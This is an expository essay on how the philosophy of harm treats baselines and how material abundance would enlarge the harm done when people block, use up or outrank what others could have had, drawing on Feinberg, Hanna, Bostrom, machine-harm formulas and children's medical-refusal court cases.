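# How abundance enlarges the harms people's choices impose on each other

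## What harm, a baseline and abundance mean

Whether a choice harms another person depends partly on what that person could otherwise have had, and this changes from one generation to the next. For example, a child might be born with a painful joint condition that neither improves nor worsens by itself. If a hospital offers a safe, free cure and the child's guardian refuses it, most people would call that a grave harm to the child. Fifty years earlier, no cure existed. A guardian who said then that he would never let doctors cure the condition would have sounded odd, but he would not have harmed the child.

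Both guardians make the same decision and both children stay in the same pain, but the later child could have had a better life than the earlier one could. Medicine is not the only thing that improves in this way. If machines could one day supply nearly anything to nearly anyone, many more decisions would resemble the later guardian's. Whether harm would really grow, or would only appear to because of how we measure it, depends on definitions that philosophers have debated for decades.

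### Harm

Much of the modern discussion starts from Joel Feinberg, an American philosopher of law, who in *Harm to Others* (1984) treated harm as a setback to interests. In an earlier essay, *Harm and Self-Interest*, he held that a person has an interest in something when she stands to gain or lose depending on how it turns out. He used the term welfare interests for interests in things she needs whatever her goals, such as health and enough money. Ulterior interests come from her own long-range aims, such as writing a book, raising a family or building a dream house. The child's joint condition sets back a welfare interest, which is a large part of why it matters so much.

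A want gives a person an interest in something only if the want is stable and deep-rooted, and if she can reasonably hope to fulfil it and can affect the outcome by her own efforts. By this test, a runner who has trained for ten years to win a race probably has an interest in coming first, but the spectators do not. Football fans who have placed no bets may badly want their team to win, but Feinberg thought that few of them lose anything except their good mood when it loses.

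Harm in this sense also differs from wrongdoing. In *Harm, History, and Counterfactuals*, Perry (2003) starts from Feinberg's analysis, which required that the person who does harm act faultily, have no excuse or justification, and violate a right. Perry drops all these conditions. He argues that someone whose action damages another's interest has harmed her, and that fault and rights bear instead on blame and liability. On his account, to harm someone is to cause an adverse effect on her interest by an act or omission. A refusal can therefore be harmful, and calling it harmful does not imply that it was wrong.

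In ordinary speech, people also blur suffering harm with harming someone. Unruh (2022), in *A Hybrid Account of Harm*, separates the two with a case in which Ann throws a stone and breaks Bob's nose. Whether Bob is in a harmed state is a separate question from whether Ann harmed him. The child of fifty years ago may well have suffered a harm, her disease, although no one alive at the time had harmed her.

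### Baselines

An adverse effect leaves someone worse off than a baseline, which is the condition one compares with her actual condition to decide whether, and how much, she was harmed. If *w* is how well she is actually doing and *b* is the baseline, the harm is *b* − *w* when that number is positive, and there is no harm otherwise. Philosophers who accept this still disagree about how to fix *b*.

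The most common answer sets *b* at how well the person would have been doing if the event had not happened. On this counterfactual comparative account, as Hanna (2015) states it in *Harm*, an event is harmful overall for a person if and only if she is better off in the closest possible world where it does not occur. That is the world where as little as possible is different apart from the event itself. In Feinberg's example, as Perry retells it, someone wrongfully detains a model, so she misses the Miss America pageant, where she would have won a million dollars. She is no poorer than before she was detained, but she has a million dollars less than she would have had. By the same measure, the later guardian does great harm and the earlier one does none, because the child would have been just as ill without the earlier guardian's refusal.

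A historical baseline sets *b* at how well the person was doing before the event. In *Kingston v. Chicago & Northwestern Railway*, a 1927 Wisconsin case that Perry discusses, two separately started fires joined and burned down a man's house. He had a house before the fires and none afterwards, so he suffered a loss against the historical baseline, even though either fire alone would have destroyed it. The guardian's refusal, by contrast, leaves the child in exactly as much pain as before, so by this baseline it makes her no worse off in either period, with or without a cure.

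In another of Feinberg's cases, a doctor treats a patient and improves his condition, but through negligence improves it less than she should have. The patient is better off than he was, and probably better off than he would have been with no treatment. He is worse off only compared with how he would have been if the doctor had done her duty. As Perry notes, Feinberg conceded that the example works only if one makes this comparison. It uses a moralised baseline, in which *b* is what the person was entitled to.

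With a moralised baseline, we must settle what guardians owe to children before we can say how much the later guardian's refusal harms the child. Tahzib, in *What Is the Explanatory Role of the Harm Principle*, traces a general version of this point to the legal philosopher Joseph Raz, who thought that judgements about harm depend on prior judgements about rights and duties. If Raz was right, we cannot use the harm to work out what the duties are.

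Non-comparative accounts reject the comparison altogether. They hold that some states are bad in themselves, and that to suffer harm is to be in one of them. Rabenberg (2015), who rejects this view, describes one version of it in *Harm*. It lists the components of a good life, such as friendship, intelligence and bodily health, sets a threshold of acceptability for each, and counts a person as suffering harm when she falls below a threshold. In the philosopher Seana Shiffrin's version, a harm is a condition that clashes severely with a person's will or is deeply foreign to it. The case that best supports such views is close to the one at the beginning of this section. Unruh imagines a patient born with a painful condition, who has never been better off and so has lost nothing. It still seems strange to deny that he suffers harm. On a non-comparative view, both children in the opening case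 are in a harmed state, and the invention of the cure changed only what other people could do about it.

Shiffrin and Rabenberg disagree about whether a billionaire who loses a thousand dollars is harmed. Shiffrin says he is not, since he remains enormously well off, while Rabenberg thinks he is, though not severely. The dispute concerns few people today, but if everyone lived as comfortably as a billionaire, it would cover most of the losses anyone could suffer.

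Comparative accounts of harm can compare either a person's overall condition or one respect at a time, and the choice matters because someone can be worse off in one respect but better off overall. Rabenberg gives the case of a drug that cures a paralysed left hand and paralyses the little finger of the right. The drug does no harm if we compare overall conditions, but does a great deal of good and a little harm if we compare one respect at a time. Someone whose income doubles while her neighbours' incomes triple may be in a similar position, if her standing among them is one of her interests.

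None of these accounts is generally accepted. Wingårdh (2026) argues against counterfactual accounts in *The real problem with counterfactual accounts of harm*, but describes them as dominant. Perry prefers a historical baseline, and so does *What it means for an event to harm* (2024). Unruh combines a historical test for losses of well-being with a non-comparative test for being badly off.

### The harm principle

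How harm is defined matters politically because of a principle John Stuart Mill set out in *On Liberty* (1859). In the passage that *Some Acts Really Harm* quotes, Mill allows a society to use power over a member against her will only to prevent harm to others, and says her own good is not a sufficient reason.

This harm principle protects more conduct when "harm" is defined narrowly. If every unfulfilled desire counted as a harm, the principle would protect very little. The Victorian Web's *Harm as the Non-Fulfilment of Desire* points out that a religious person would then suffer harm from what other people do in private, merely because he wants them to stop. Feinberg excludes many such complaints by requiring a real stake. A high baseline can still admit others, because the more a person could have had, the more of her neighbours' choices leave her with less than that.

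### Abundance

Abundance here means that goods that can be reproduced are available to everyone at almost no cost, while some things stay fixed in supply. In *Deep Utopia*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2024) considers an extreme version, in which people develop superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) safely, govern it well and make good use of the "cornucopian wealth" that follows. In this "solved world", human labour is obsolete and the practical problems are gone. Older utopias, as Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review* of the book observes, mostly kept scarcity and illness but imagined that society handled them better, with fair distribution and good free health care.

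His stages begin with a post-scarcity society, which has plenty of goods, and a post-work society, which no longer needs anyone to have a job. In the next stage, which he calls a post-instrumental society, machines are better than people at almost anything a person might do for a practical reason, including for her own benefit. Hammerton (2024), in a review also titled *Deep Utopia*, gives two of the book's examples: tiny robots that condition the body during sleep, so that nobody needs to exercise, and brain editing that makes study pointless. Cuthbertson, in *AI and the meaning of life*, adds the last stage, a "plastic" utopia in which people can reshape their bodies and minds as they like.

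Bostrom does not predict that all this will happen, and he is not promoting it. In *The path to utopia* (2024), an episode of the Clearer Thinking podcast, he said that the book sets aside how to get there safely so that it can ask what people would want if they did. The picture is useful as a limiting case even to someone who doubts it will happen, because abundance comes in degrees. The guardian's case, for example, could arise after fifty years of medical research, without superintelligence.

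Bostrom connects abundance and harm directly in a passage of the book that Cuthbertson quotes. He writes that a superintelligent AI could build a perfect substitute for a parent, and that you might then be "slightly harming your child whenever you indulged in some DIY parenting". The parent may be doing only what loving parents do today, and the child may be no worse off than he was last week and not badly off by any ordinary standard. He is worse off only than he would have been in the machine's care, so "harming" fits if the baseline is counterfactual. It fits a moralised baseline only if children are entitled to the best care that anyone could supply, which is a much larger claim.

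Some things would stay scarce even in the solved world. Food, medicine, clothing, software and most manufactured things can become very cheap, because making another copy takes little besides energy, materials and work that machines can do. Land can't be copied this way, which is why The Economist's *If AI advances mean machines can do the work* calls the label "post-scarcity" slightly misleading. It suggests that if people became extremely rich without settling space, housing could absorb much of the new wealth, as it does in rich countries now. Settling space would add a finite amount of room, but it couldn't duplicate a particular hillside.

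Abundance does not increase the supply of particular people's attention either. A couple may want a wedding speech in the words of the bride's oldest friend, even if a machine could write a better one. In the Clearer Thinking interview, Bostrom accepts that when one person wants another to do something herself, nobody else can do it for her. He is less sure how much of this demand will last, since people who grow up with charming artificial companions may care less about human company than their elders expect.

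First place is scarce for a purely logical reason. However rich the world becomes, two people cannot both own its largest yacht. In *Evolutionary Considerations Against a Plastic Utopia*, the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel (2025) names two important exceptions to the idea that technology could give people whatever they want. One is positional goods, whose value to the holder depends on how much she has compared with others, and the other is control over other people. Bostrom discusses both, but Schwitzgebel thinks he underrates them. Schwitzgebel also argues that self-copying AI systems would multiply until they ran up against limits of energy and space, which are finite even if their descendants spread outwards at nearly the speed of light. Unlike the scarcity of first place, this argument depends on a speculative forecast about evolution among machines, which could easily be wrong.

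In a world like this, one person's choice can still leave another with less than she might have had, in three main ways. A person can keep a willing provider (anyone or anything able and ready to supply a good) from supplying a dependent (someone whose access to goods depends on someone else's decisions), as the guardian does. A person can use up a contested resource, something in fixed supply that others also want. Or a person can rise in a ranking that others care about, which pushes them down.

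## Why the same act costs others more when more could be provided

Suppose a neighbour cuts off a woman's supply of the goods she depends on, and her welfare falls to 10 units. He has made her 10 units worse off if the supply would have kept her at 20, but 90 units worse off if it would have kept her at 100. His act may be the same in both cases, and she ends up living in the same way.

On the counterfactual comparative account, the harm an act does to someone is *b* − *w*, where *b* is how well off she would have been without the act and *w* is how well off she is given the act. Abundance raises *b*, but it raises *w* only if it also improves what she has to fall back on. Otherwise, the same act harms her more.

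These numbers stand for welfare, which probably rises more slowly than the quantity of goods. If each doubling of her goods adds 10 to her welfare, raising it from 10 to 100 takes nine doublings, or about five hundred times as many goods. The harm then grows much more slowly than the economy, but it still grows.

### Repair

The subtraction leaves out how long a loss lasts, and abundance shortens most losses. Take the numbers above as welfare per day. In the poorer world, the woman might need thirty days to find another supplier, so the neighbour costs her 10 a day for thirty days, or 300 in all. In the richer world she loses 90 a day, but if a machine restores the supply within the hour, she loses less than 4 in total. In general,

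total harm = (*b* − *w*) × *t*,

where *t* is the time until someone makes good the loss. The daily gap is nine times larger in the richer world, so the total falls as long as repair becomes more than nine times faster.

This is a reconstruction from the definitions, and none of the philosophers discussed below puts it in these terms. If it is right, abundance should make most everyday damage less harmful. Wrecking a stranger's car today may cost him months of savings, but he would lose very little if a new car arrived the same afternoon.

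The harm grows only where repair fails to keep pace, which seems to happen for three reasons. First, someone may have the authority to refuse the repair, as a guardian can for a child. If the refusal lasts thirty days, the loss is 2,700 in the richer world and 300 in the poorer one. Second, the thing lost may be fixed in supply, like land, time or life. A machine can restart the woman's supply, but it can't give back the years she went without it, and killing her takes more from her if medicine could have given her another five hundred healthy years. Third, the good may be rank. A runner who loses first place can regain it only by taking it from whoever holds it now, so the repair moves the loss to someone else.

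### Batman's golf clubs

All of this assumes that leaving someone worse off than she could have been harms her. The philosopher Ben Bradley doubts it, and his counterexample has become standard. Batman buys a set of golf clubs for Robin, who would have been happy to get them, but the Joker persuades Batman to keep them. Robin is worse off than he would have been if Batman had given him the clubs. Bradley thinks Batman has only failed to benefit Robin, and the counterfactual account is wrong to count this as harm. The objection matters more as people get richer, because there are more benefits they could give but don't.

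Hanna defends the account, pointing out that it doesn't turn every withheld benefit into a harm. If Batman considers giving Robin the Batmobile and decides against it, Robin may have lost nothing, since Batman might otherwise have stayed undecided or never thought of it. The golf clubs are different because Batman already meant to hand them over. Hanna argues that the Joker harms Robin only by getting Batman to change his mind. Batman's change of mind has the same effect on Robin, so it must harm him too, though only a little.

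For readers who still can't see any harm in this, Hanna suggests a minimum size, below which a loss doesn't count as a harm. With a fixed minimum, abundance would create new harms as well as enlarge existing ones. If the minimum were 25, cutting off the woman's supply wouldn't count as a harm in the poorer world, where she loses 10, but would in the richer one, where she loses 90.

Hanna also considers a version in which Batman was going to give Robin a large sum of money. He accepts that the harm is much bigger in this version, but denies that Batman must therefore have a very strong reason to give the money, because the size of a harm doesn't determine how much it matters morally. So someone who agrees with Hanna can accept that the neighbour's act does nine times as much harm in the richer world without accepting that it is nine times as bad.

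Justin Klocksiem, whose view Hanna discusses, instead considers how easily things could have gone better. We tend to see a harm if a person was about to receive something and an intervention stopped her, but a failure to benefit if she would have received it only through an intervention. In his example, Archie buys a hat for Jughead and then keeps it. Klocksiem assumes that Archie was never likely to part with the hat, so Jughead lost nothing when Archie changed his mind. Hanna replies that this depends on why Archie kept it. If he did so only because a snobbish critic mocked the hat, he might easily have given it away.

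Abundance would change many verdicts under Klocksiem's test. Getting medicine to a remote village today takes an expedition, and someone who doesn't mount one merely fails to help. If machines routinely delivered medicine everywhere, keeping it out of the village would take a deliberate act, and that act would look like a harm.

*Harm, Failing to Benefit, and the Counterfactual Comparative Account* (2022) proposes a different reply, which separates whether there is a harm from who is responsible for it. One could then say that Robin's loss grows with the value of the gift and still deny that Batman is responsible for that loss.

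*Harming as making worse off* (Purves 2019) keeps the counterfactual comparison but adds that an event harms someone only if it makes her as badly off as she is, rather than merely allowing her to be. For example, someone who pulls away the net beneath a falling acrobat makes her hit the ground. Similarly, the Joker would make Robin go without the clubs by taking them from Robin's porch, whereas Batman would merely allow it by putting them back in his own garage. If Purves is right, Batman does no harm by keeping his own clubs, however valuable they become, but a stranger who intercepts a gift does more harm the more the gift was worth. Purves acknowledges that this requires a real difference between making and allowing, and argues that rival accounts rely on one too.

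Purves reports Neil Feit's argument that failing to benefit someone can itself be a harm. Abundance has its largest effect under this view, because even people who only keep what is theirs may do more harm as the benefits they withhold improve.

Immerman, in *The Worse Than Nothing Account of Harm and the Preemption Problem*, instead holds that you harm someone if and only if you leave her worse off than if you had done nothing at all. By this test, Batman doesn't harm Robin even if he gives the clubs to the Joker. Immerman accepts that a man who adopts a dog and neglects it also does no harm in this sense, but he thinks such neglect can be far worse than a minor harm, such as stepping on a stranger's foot.

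On Immerman's account, the harm a person does by refusing a treatment would depend heavily on a machine's default setting. If the machine delivers the treatment unless someone objects, a person who objects leaves the patient worse off than if he had done nothing, and the harm grows with what the treatment could achieve. If the machine instead waits for his consent, staying silent counts as doing nothing, so he does no harm even if the treatment would have saved the patient's life. It seems odd that a default setting should matter so much, although laws on organ donation already depend on the same choice.

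Better alternatives can also make a kindness look like a harm. In *More Problems for the Counterfactual Comparative Account of Harm and Benefit*, Carlson (2018) imagines that you invite a friend to a party she enjoys, but that someone would otherwise have taken her to a concert she'd have enjoyed more. On the counterfactual account, your invitation harmed her. If machines could always arrange something better, many ordinary kindnesses would count as harms on this account. Immerman's account avoids this, since the party is better than nothing.

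Carlson gives another case that bears on how to interpret the growing numbers. A player can throw a dart at either of two boards. The first pays $1,000, and a thin ring around it pays $1,200, but she isn't good enough to hit the ring on purpose. The second board pays $100. Suppose that if she hits the first board, she would otherwise have hit the ring, and if she hits the second, she would otherwise have missed everything. Then she harms herself by $200 if she hits the first board and benefits herself by $100 if she hits the second. Yet she has no reason to prefer the second board.

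So a larger harm doesn't always mean a worse choice, because each act has its own baseline. A woman who lives at 90 and could have had 100 has suffered as much harm as one who lives at 10 and could have had 20. Carlson considers comparing every act with the best one open to the agent, which gives the right order in the darts case. This comparison would also count every act short of the best as a harm, and the number of such acts would grow as the best improved. Carlson finds that it doesn't solve the problem for events nobody chooses, such as the fall of a coin.

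### When the loss would have happened anyway

Sometimes another supplier steps in as soon as the neighbour cuts the woman off. Her loss is then repaired so quickly that she stays close to 100. It seems right to say that he has done her little harm, although he may have meant to do a great deal.

Measuring harm against a baseline is more awkward when a second neighbour would have cut the supply if the first had not. The woman would have fallen to 10 either way, so her baseline is also 10 and the first neighbour has done no harm, whether the supply was worth 20 or 100. The second neighbour never touched the supply. If it was worth 100, the woman has lost 90, and it seems that nobody harmed her. Philosophers call this the preemption problem. In Bradley's version, Batman dies of a heart attack just before a flaming cannonball would have killed him, so the heart attack apparently did him no harm.

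Hanna answers that the heart attack was harmful in one respect but not overall. He draws on Feit's idea that several events can harm someone together even if none of them does so alone. The same idea can apply to the two neighbours. Their acts together leave the woman 90 worse off, and the first neighbour's act harms her as part of that group. The joint harm still grows with abundance, even though the overall harm each man does separately does not.

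A person can also have his own backup plan. In a case by the philosopher Alastair Norcross, the basketball coach Bobby Knight loses his temper with a philosopher and chokes him, but would have torn him apart if anger management had not taught him some restraint. The ordinary counterfactual account implies that the choking did the philosopher good. For free acts like this one, Hanna therefore compares the victim's actual condition with how he would have been if Knight had not tried to hurt him at all. By the same test, a neighbour can't excuse cutting a pipe by saying he would otherwise have blown it up. The woman's baseline is 100, because she would have had her supply if he had not tried to stop it.

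Immerman reaches the same verdict about Knight by asking what would have happened if Knight had done nothing. He objects that Hanna's test gives the wrong answer if Knight, when not trying to hurt people, would hit them with a baseball bat to improve them. But Immerman does count what other people would have done. If I dislocate a pedestrian's shoulder while pulling her out of the path of a drunk driver, I have benefited her, because the driver would otherwise have hit her. By that reasoning, the first of the two neighbours apparently does no harm either, since the second would have acted if the first had not. This excuse would become more useful in a rich society if many people stood ready to block the same thing.

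Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022) offer a way to avoid this result in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*. They ask whether an act caused a bad outcome, and they allow some facts to stay fixed while they imagine the act away. The cannonball did not kill Batman. If we keep that fixed and remove the heart attack, Batman lives, so the heart attack caused his death. Similarly, the second neighbour never cut the supply. If we keep that fixed and remove the first neighbour's act, the woman has 100, so the first neighbour caused her loss after all.

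### Accounts on which the harm need not grow

A historical baseline counters only part of the argument. If the woman already lived at 100 before the neighbour cut her off, she has lost 90 by that measure too. But if she has always lived at 10 and he stops an imminent improvement, he has not harmed her by that measure, whether she would have risen to 20 or to 100. Perry's historical account therefore gives little support to the claim that abundance makes refusals more harmful.

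The historical baseline also has an awkward consequence. Immerman, in *Harm, baselines, and the worse than nothing account*, describes a patient whose illness keeps getting worse. A doctor slows the decline, but the patient is still sicker after treatment than before, so a simple before-and-after comparison implies that the doctor harmed him. We can avoid this by counting only losses that the treatment caused. But then someone who skins your knee while pushing you out of the way of a car has harmed you, though Immerman thinks she has done you good overall.

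The argument has even less force against a non-comparative account of harm. The woman lives at 10 in both worlds, so any harm she suffers is the same in both.

Norcross would question whether there is a single baseline to rise. He holds that an act harms someone if it leaves her worse off than the appropriate alternative would have, and that the conversation determines which alternative is appropriate. People who take automatic supply for granted may be right that the neighbour harmed the woman by 90, while people comparing him with an even more destructive neighbour may be right that he benefited her. Abundance could therefore change what people call harm by changing which alternatives come to mind, even if there is no single amount of harm that grows.

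Immerman objects that telling the Knight story brings up the alternative in which Knight tears his victim apart, yet the choking still seems harmful. Norcross must either accept the wrong verdict or explain why that alternative isn't appropriate. Immerman adds that what we ought to do can hardly depend on what we are talking about. Norcross largely concedes this, and concludes that harm has no fundamental role in ethics. But even he can say that one outcome is 90 better for the woman than the other. Carlson notes that, on Norcross's view, facts about harm are just facts like this one, and a consequentialist can weigh them without using the word "harm".

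### A definition for machines

Someone who programs a machine to avoid harm has to choose in advance what to compare the results of its actions with. *Counterfactual harm* (Richens, Beard and Thompson, 2022) begins with a disease that kills half the people who get it. One treatment cures 60 per cent of patients and does nothing for the rest, half of whom recover anyway. Another cures 80 per cent and kills the other 20 per cent. Both have an 80 per cent survival rate, so a machine that compared only survival rates would rank them equally. Doctors prefer the first because it never kills anyone who would otherwise have lived, while half of the patients killed by the second, or one in ten of all those treated, would have recovered without treatment.

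To capture this difference, the three researchers use a structural causal model, which is a set of equations for what causes what, with random terms for factors nobody observes. The model allows a machine to estimate what would have happened to the same patient if it had acted differently. They then choose a default action and define the harm of an act *a* as the expected value of

max(0, *U*(default) − *U*(*a*)),

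where *U* is how good the outcome is for the patient, and the expectation takes account of everything the machine knows about what actually happened. The maximum keeps cases where the patient gained from cancelling out cases where she lost. Expected benefit works the same way in reverse.

The harm the machine calculates depends on the default, which is the action it compares the doctor's choice with. If the default is no treatment, a doctor who does nothing harms nobody. Richens and colleagues suggest that for negligence the natural default is standard clinical practice. If standard practice is the first treatment, 30 per cent of patients die because of the same inaction, since 80 per cent would have survived with the treatment and only 50 per cent survive without it. If a better treatment becomes standard, the harm of doing nothing rises again. The formula doesn't determine whether the default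 should change as medicine improves.

Richens and colleagues prove that expected benefit minus expected harm always equals the difference in expected utility between the act and the default. A machine that only maximises utility will therefore accept any amount of extra harm for an equal amount of extra benefit. To prevent this, they subtract λ times the harm from the utility, where λ sets how strongly the machine avoids harm. They tested the idea on a model of drug doses fitted to data from a randomised trial. Their method found doses that worked just as well as those chosen by the usual method but did significantly less harm.

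A machine with a high λ would behave very differently in a rich society depending on its default. If the default were to provide nothing, withholding goods from people would not count as a harm. If the default were to provide the best available, every shortfall would count as a harm, and the penalties would grow as the machine's abilities improved.

Beckers and colleagues measure harm against a default level of welfare rather than a default action. On their definition, an act harms someone only if it causes her to end up below that level when she could have been better off. Robin isn't entitled to expect golf clubs, so his default is to have none, and Batman doesn't harm him by not giving him any. But if Robin has been Batman's caddy for years and received new clubs every season, his default plausibly includes them. For the same reason, a customer who leaves no tip may harm a waiter in the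 United States but not in a European country where nobody expects one.

Measuring harm against a default can stop the harm from growing as the supply grows. If the woman's default is 20 and we count only how far she falls below it, the neighbour's harm to her is 10 whether the supply would have given her 20 or 100. The harm reaches 90 only if the default rises to 100. If expectations set the default, it probably would rise, since people who have always had something tend to expect it. But Beckers and colleagues offer no general rule for choosing the default and regard this flexibility as an advantage.

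They also show that whether an act counts as a strict harm can depend on which options are considered. Bob's self-driving car swerves into a safety fence to avoid a stationary car, and he is injured. If its only other option was to hit the stationary car, which would have hurt him more, then it harmed him but did not "strictly" harm him. Bob says that it should have alerted him, because he could have steered around the stationary car and escaped unhurt. If he is right, adding that option to the model makes the injury a strict harm. More capable machines would have more such options, so more of their actions could look harmful compared with an alternative they did not take.

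Later work also measures harm against a chosen alternative. *Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets* (2024) studies systems that help human experts make predictions. Such a system can harm only when the expert would have been right on her own, and the paper shows how to keep average harm below a limit the user chooses. *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that an action that does better on average than the alternative can still harm a large share of people if its effects vary a lot between them.

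Sawant and Stensrud (2025), in *Counterfactual Harm*, found a more basic problem with a simpler definition, which counts how many patients do worse than under standard care but ignores how much worse. They invented a tuberculosis example with three options:

| Option | Outcomes |
|---|---|
| No treatment | 1/6 die; 5/6 keep a latent infection |
| Strong antibiotics | 1/2 develop extensively drug-resistant disease; 1/2 recover with side effects |
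| Weak antibiotics | 5/6 develop disease resistant to weak antibiotics; 1/6 recover without side effects |

At least half the patients do better on strong antibiotics than on no treatment, and at least half do better on weak antibiotics than on strong ones. A hospital that switches whenever a new treatment helps at least as many patients as it harms would therefore move from no treatment to strong antibiotics, and then to weak ones. But weak antibiotics leave at least two thirds of patients worse off than no treatment would. If we score the six possible outcomes from 1 for death to 6 for a full cure without side effects, all three options average 3.5. This is one reason Sawant and Stensrud prefer to compare averages.

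The circle appears because each new treatment becomes the baseline for the next. Richens and colleagues avoid the circle if they keep one default throughout, because each option then gets a single score. But with a fixed default, they would eventually be comparing new treatments with a standard of care that no hospital still offers.

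## Blocking what others would provide to children and other dependents

A mother whose son falls ill in a village with no doctor may fail to save him, but she can't prevent anyone else from saving him. If a clinic with a cure opens next door, she can block his treatment just by leaving a form unsigned, because the staff won't treat a small child without a guardian's consent. She may be as passive as before, but the clinic is willing to treat him, and now only her decision keeps him from the cure.

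With abundance, more providers would be willing to give children more kinds of goods, but children would still need their guardians' permission to receive them. It matters whether a guardian who refuses does harm or only allows it, because many philosophers think doing harm is much harder to justify than allowing it.

### Barriers to rescue

Several standard examples come from the philosopher Jeff McMahan's *Killing, letting die, and withdrawing aid* (1993). In one, someone jumps from a burning building and a firefighter puts a net beneath him. If the man's enemy pulls the net away, the enemy seems to kill him. If the firefighter moves the net to catch two other people, she seems only to let him die. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doing vs. Allowing Harm*, McMahan concludes that a person who withdraws protection merely allows harm if and only if she provided the protection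 herself and it either needs more from her or has not yet started to work.

If we extend this rule to cover refusing protection as well as withdrawing it, the mother does harm by refusing the cure, because it comes from the clinic, not her. If she had been making the medicine herself and stopped, she would only be allowing harm.

The enemy is malicious while the firefighter is trying to save lives, and this difference in motive may affect how we classify what they do. The philosopher Samuel Rickless thinks it does. He holds that people who remove a barrier to harm merely allow the harm, even if they act out of malice. *The Doctrine of Doing and Allowing I* tests this using two cases with the same motive. A man needs a net to save his wife from another burning building. If he takes his own net from under the falling stranger, he seems only to refuse his help. If the net belongs to the stranger,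 he seems to do harm by taking it.

Woollard (2013), in *If This Is My Body*, builds her account on this difference. In her main example, a poisonous snake has bitten Bob, who will die unless he drives to hospital at once. The only car nearby is shielding Victor from a rolling boulder. Woollard thinks that by driving it away, Bob merely allows harm to Victor if the car belongs to Bob, but does harm if it belongs to Victor. Her reason is that something belongs to a person only if others normally may not interfere with it or require him to use it for their benefit. Even a borrowed car can belong to him in this sense.

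*Barry and Øverland on doing, allowing, and enabling harm* (Woollard 2019) extends the same idea to stopping a barrier from forming, which is closer to what the mother does. Woollard holds that it matters who has a claim to the barrier on grounds other than need. A child whose public health service entitles him to a treatment has such a claim, and his mother has no claim to the treatment that would let her keep it from him. The case is less clear if the clinic is a charity that may give its drugs to anyone it likes. If the mother would have to buy the drugs with her own savings, declining to buy them would merely allow harm.

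In *Killing, Letting Die and Preventing People from Being Saved* (1999), Matthew Hanser argues that preventing a rescue belongs in a third category, separate from killing and letting die. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he thinks it is in itself no worse than letting someone die, but is worse if the resources the victim needs don't belong to the person who blocks them. His view therefore also counts against the mother who refuses the clinic's cure.

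Christian Barry and Gerhard Øverland, whose work Woollard discusses, also use a third category, enabling harm. In their example, a cart is rolling towards Bill, and Sue removes a rock that would have stopped it. They found that people disagree about whether Sue does harm or merely allows it. People are more inclined to say she does harm if she knows Bill will be badly hurt and could easily have left the rock alone. Barry and Øverland conclude that people must make greater sacrifices to avoid enabling harm than to avoid allowing it, but smaller sacrifices than to avoid doing it.

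Whether someone does harm or only allows it matters less for a parent than for a stranger. On most of these accounts, parents who don't feed their child only allow him to starve, but that doesn't excuse them, because they have a duty to feed him. A stranger usually has no duty to bring the child food, so the case against a stranger who blocks a food delivery depends much more on whether blocking it is worse than failing to help.

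Leggatt and Burrows (2024) explain in *Tindall and another v Chief Constable of Thames Valley Police* that English negligence law also separates making matters worse from failing to improve them. In one case they review, a fire brigade turned off a working sprinkler system and the building burned down. The brigade was liable because it had made matters worse. In another, a public board took 178 days to stop a flood that it could have stopped in 14, but it was not liable because the land would have flooded for at least as long without the board's work.

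The Tindall case concerned a willing helper, Martin Kendall, who skidded on black ice, got out of his car and waved at other drivers to slow down. He then called the police and left in an ambulance after they arrived. The police later took away their warning sign and drove off. Within half an hour another driver skidded on the same ice and hit Malcolm Tindall's car, killing Tindall. His widow argued that Kendall would have kept warning people if the police had not come. The Supreme Court accepted that someone who deters a rescuer can make matters worse, but dismissed her claim because she had not alleged that the officers knew, or should have known, what Kendall had been doing.

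Like Immerman, the judges compare the victim's position with what it would have been if the defendant had done nothing. Abundance can therefore increase the liability of someone who interferes with a provider, but not of someone who provides nothing, unless he has a special duty, as parents do.

### Childhood leukaemia

Medicine has already greatly raised the baseline for some children. Survival from acute lymphoblastic leukaemia, a blood cancer and the most common cancer in children, rose from less than 10 per cent in the 1960s to about 90 per cent now, according to *Causes of Death in Childhood Acute Lymphoblastic Leukemia*. Much of the change came quickly. In Queensland, Australia, *Childhood cancer survival trends in Queensland 1956-80* found that five-year survival was 2.2 per cent in the earliest group of patients and 6.6 per cent in the next, then rose to 45 per cent in the first of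 two groups from 1973 to 1980.

Suppose a child with leukaemia will die very soon without treatment and will live another 75 years if doctors cure her. If treatment cures 10 per cent of children, a parent who refuses it deprives her of 0.10 × 75 = 7.5 expected years of life. If it cures 90 per cent, the same refusal deprives her of 67.5 years.

This is a simplification, partly because some children survive for five years but die of the disease later. *Childhood leukaemia* estimated that the proportion cured, for all types of leukaemia together, rose from 25 per cent of children diagnosed in 1971–75 to 68 per cent of those diagnosed in 1991–95. With these figures, the expected loss from refusing would have grown from about 19 years to 51.

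Expected years lost are also an average, and a particular child may lose far more or far less. When treatment cured one child in ten, a refusal most likely made no difference, because the child would probably have died even with treatment. On the counterfactual account, a parent who refused deprived the child of either 75 years or almost nothing, and nobody could tell which. Once treatment cures nine in ten, a parent who refuses very probably deprives the child of most of her life. Better medicine therefore makes a refusal much more likely to do harm, although a child whom treatment would have saved loses no more than before.

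The baseline still depends on where a child lives. *Treatment of Pediatric Acute Lymphoblastic Leukemia* reports five-year survival above 90 per cent in most high-income countries, but substantially lower rates in poorer ones. Refusing treatment in a poorer country therefore takes fewer expected years of life from a child.

### Refused chemotherapy in court

Judges have had to rule on such refusals. In 2009, Daniel Hauser, a 13-year-old in Minnesota with Hodgkin's lymphoma, stopped chemotherapy after one round because he and his parents preferred natural remedies. Doctors put his chance of survival at about 90 per cent with treatment and about 5 per cent without it. If a cure would have given him another 65 years, refusing treatment would have reduced his life expectancy by about 55 years. The judge found that his parents were neglecting his medical needs, and Daniel resumed chemotherapy.

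In *Newmark v. Williams* (1991), Delaware's Supreme Court refused to order chemotherapy for Colin Newmark, a three-year-old with a fast-growing lymphoma. His parents were Christian Scientists who wanted to rely on prayer. Doctors thought that intensive chemotherapy had a 40 per cent chance of saving him and that he would die within months without it. The treatment would have been painful and might itself have killed him. Colin died soon after the ruling.

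A 40 per cent chance of another 75 years is worth 30 expected years, four times the loss from refusing a treatment that cures one child in ten. The Delaware court considered both the treatment's chance of working and what the boy would have to go through, so it was clearly not just counting expected years. If doctors could have offered a gentle treatment that nearly always worked, the parents would very probably have lost.

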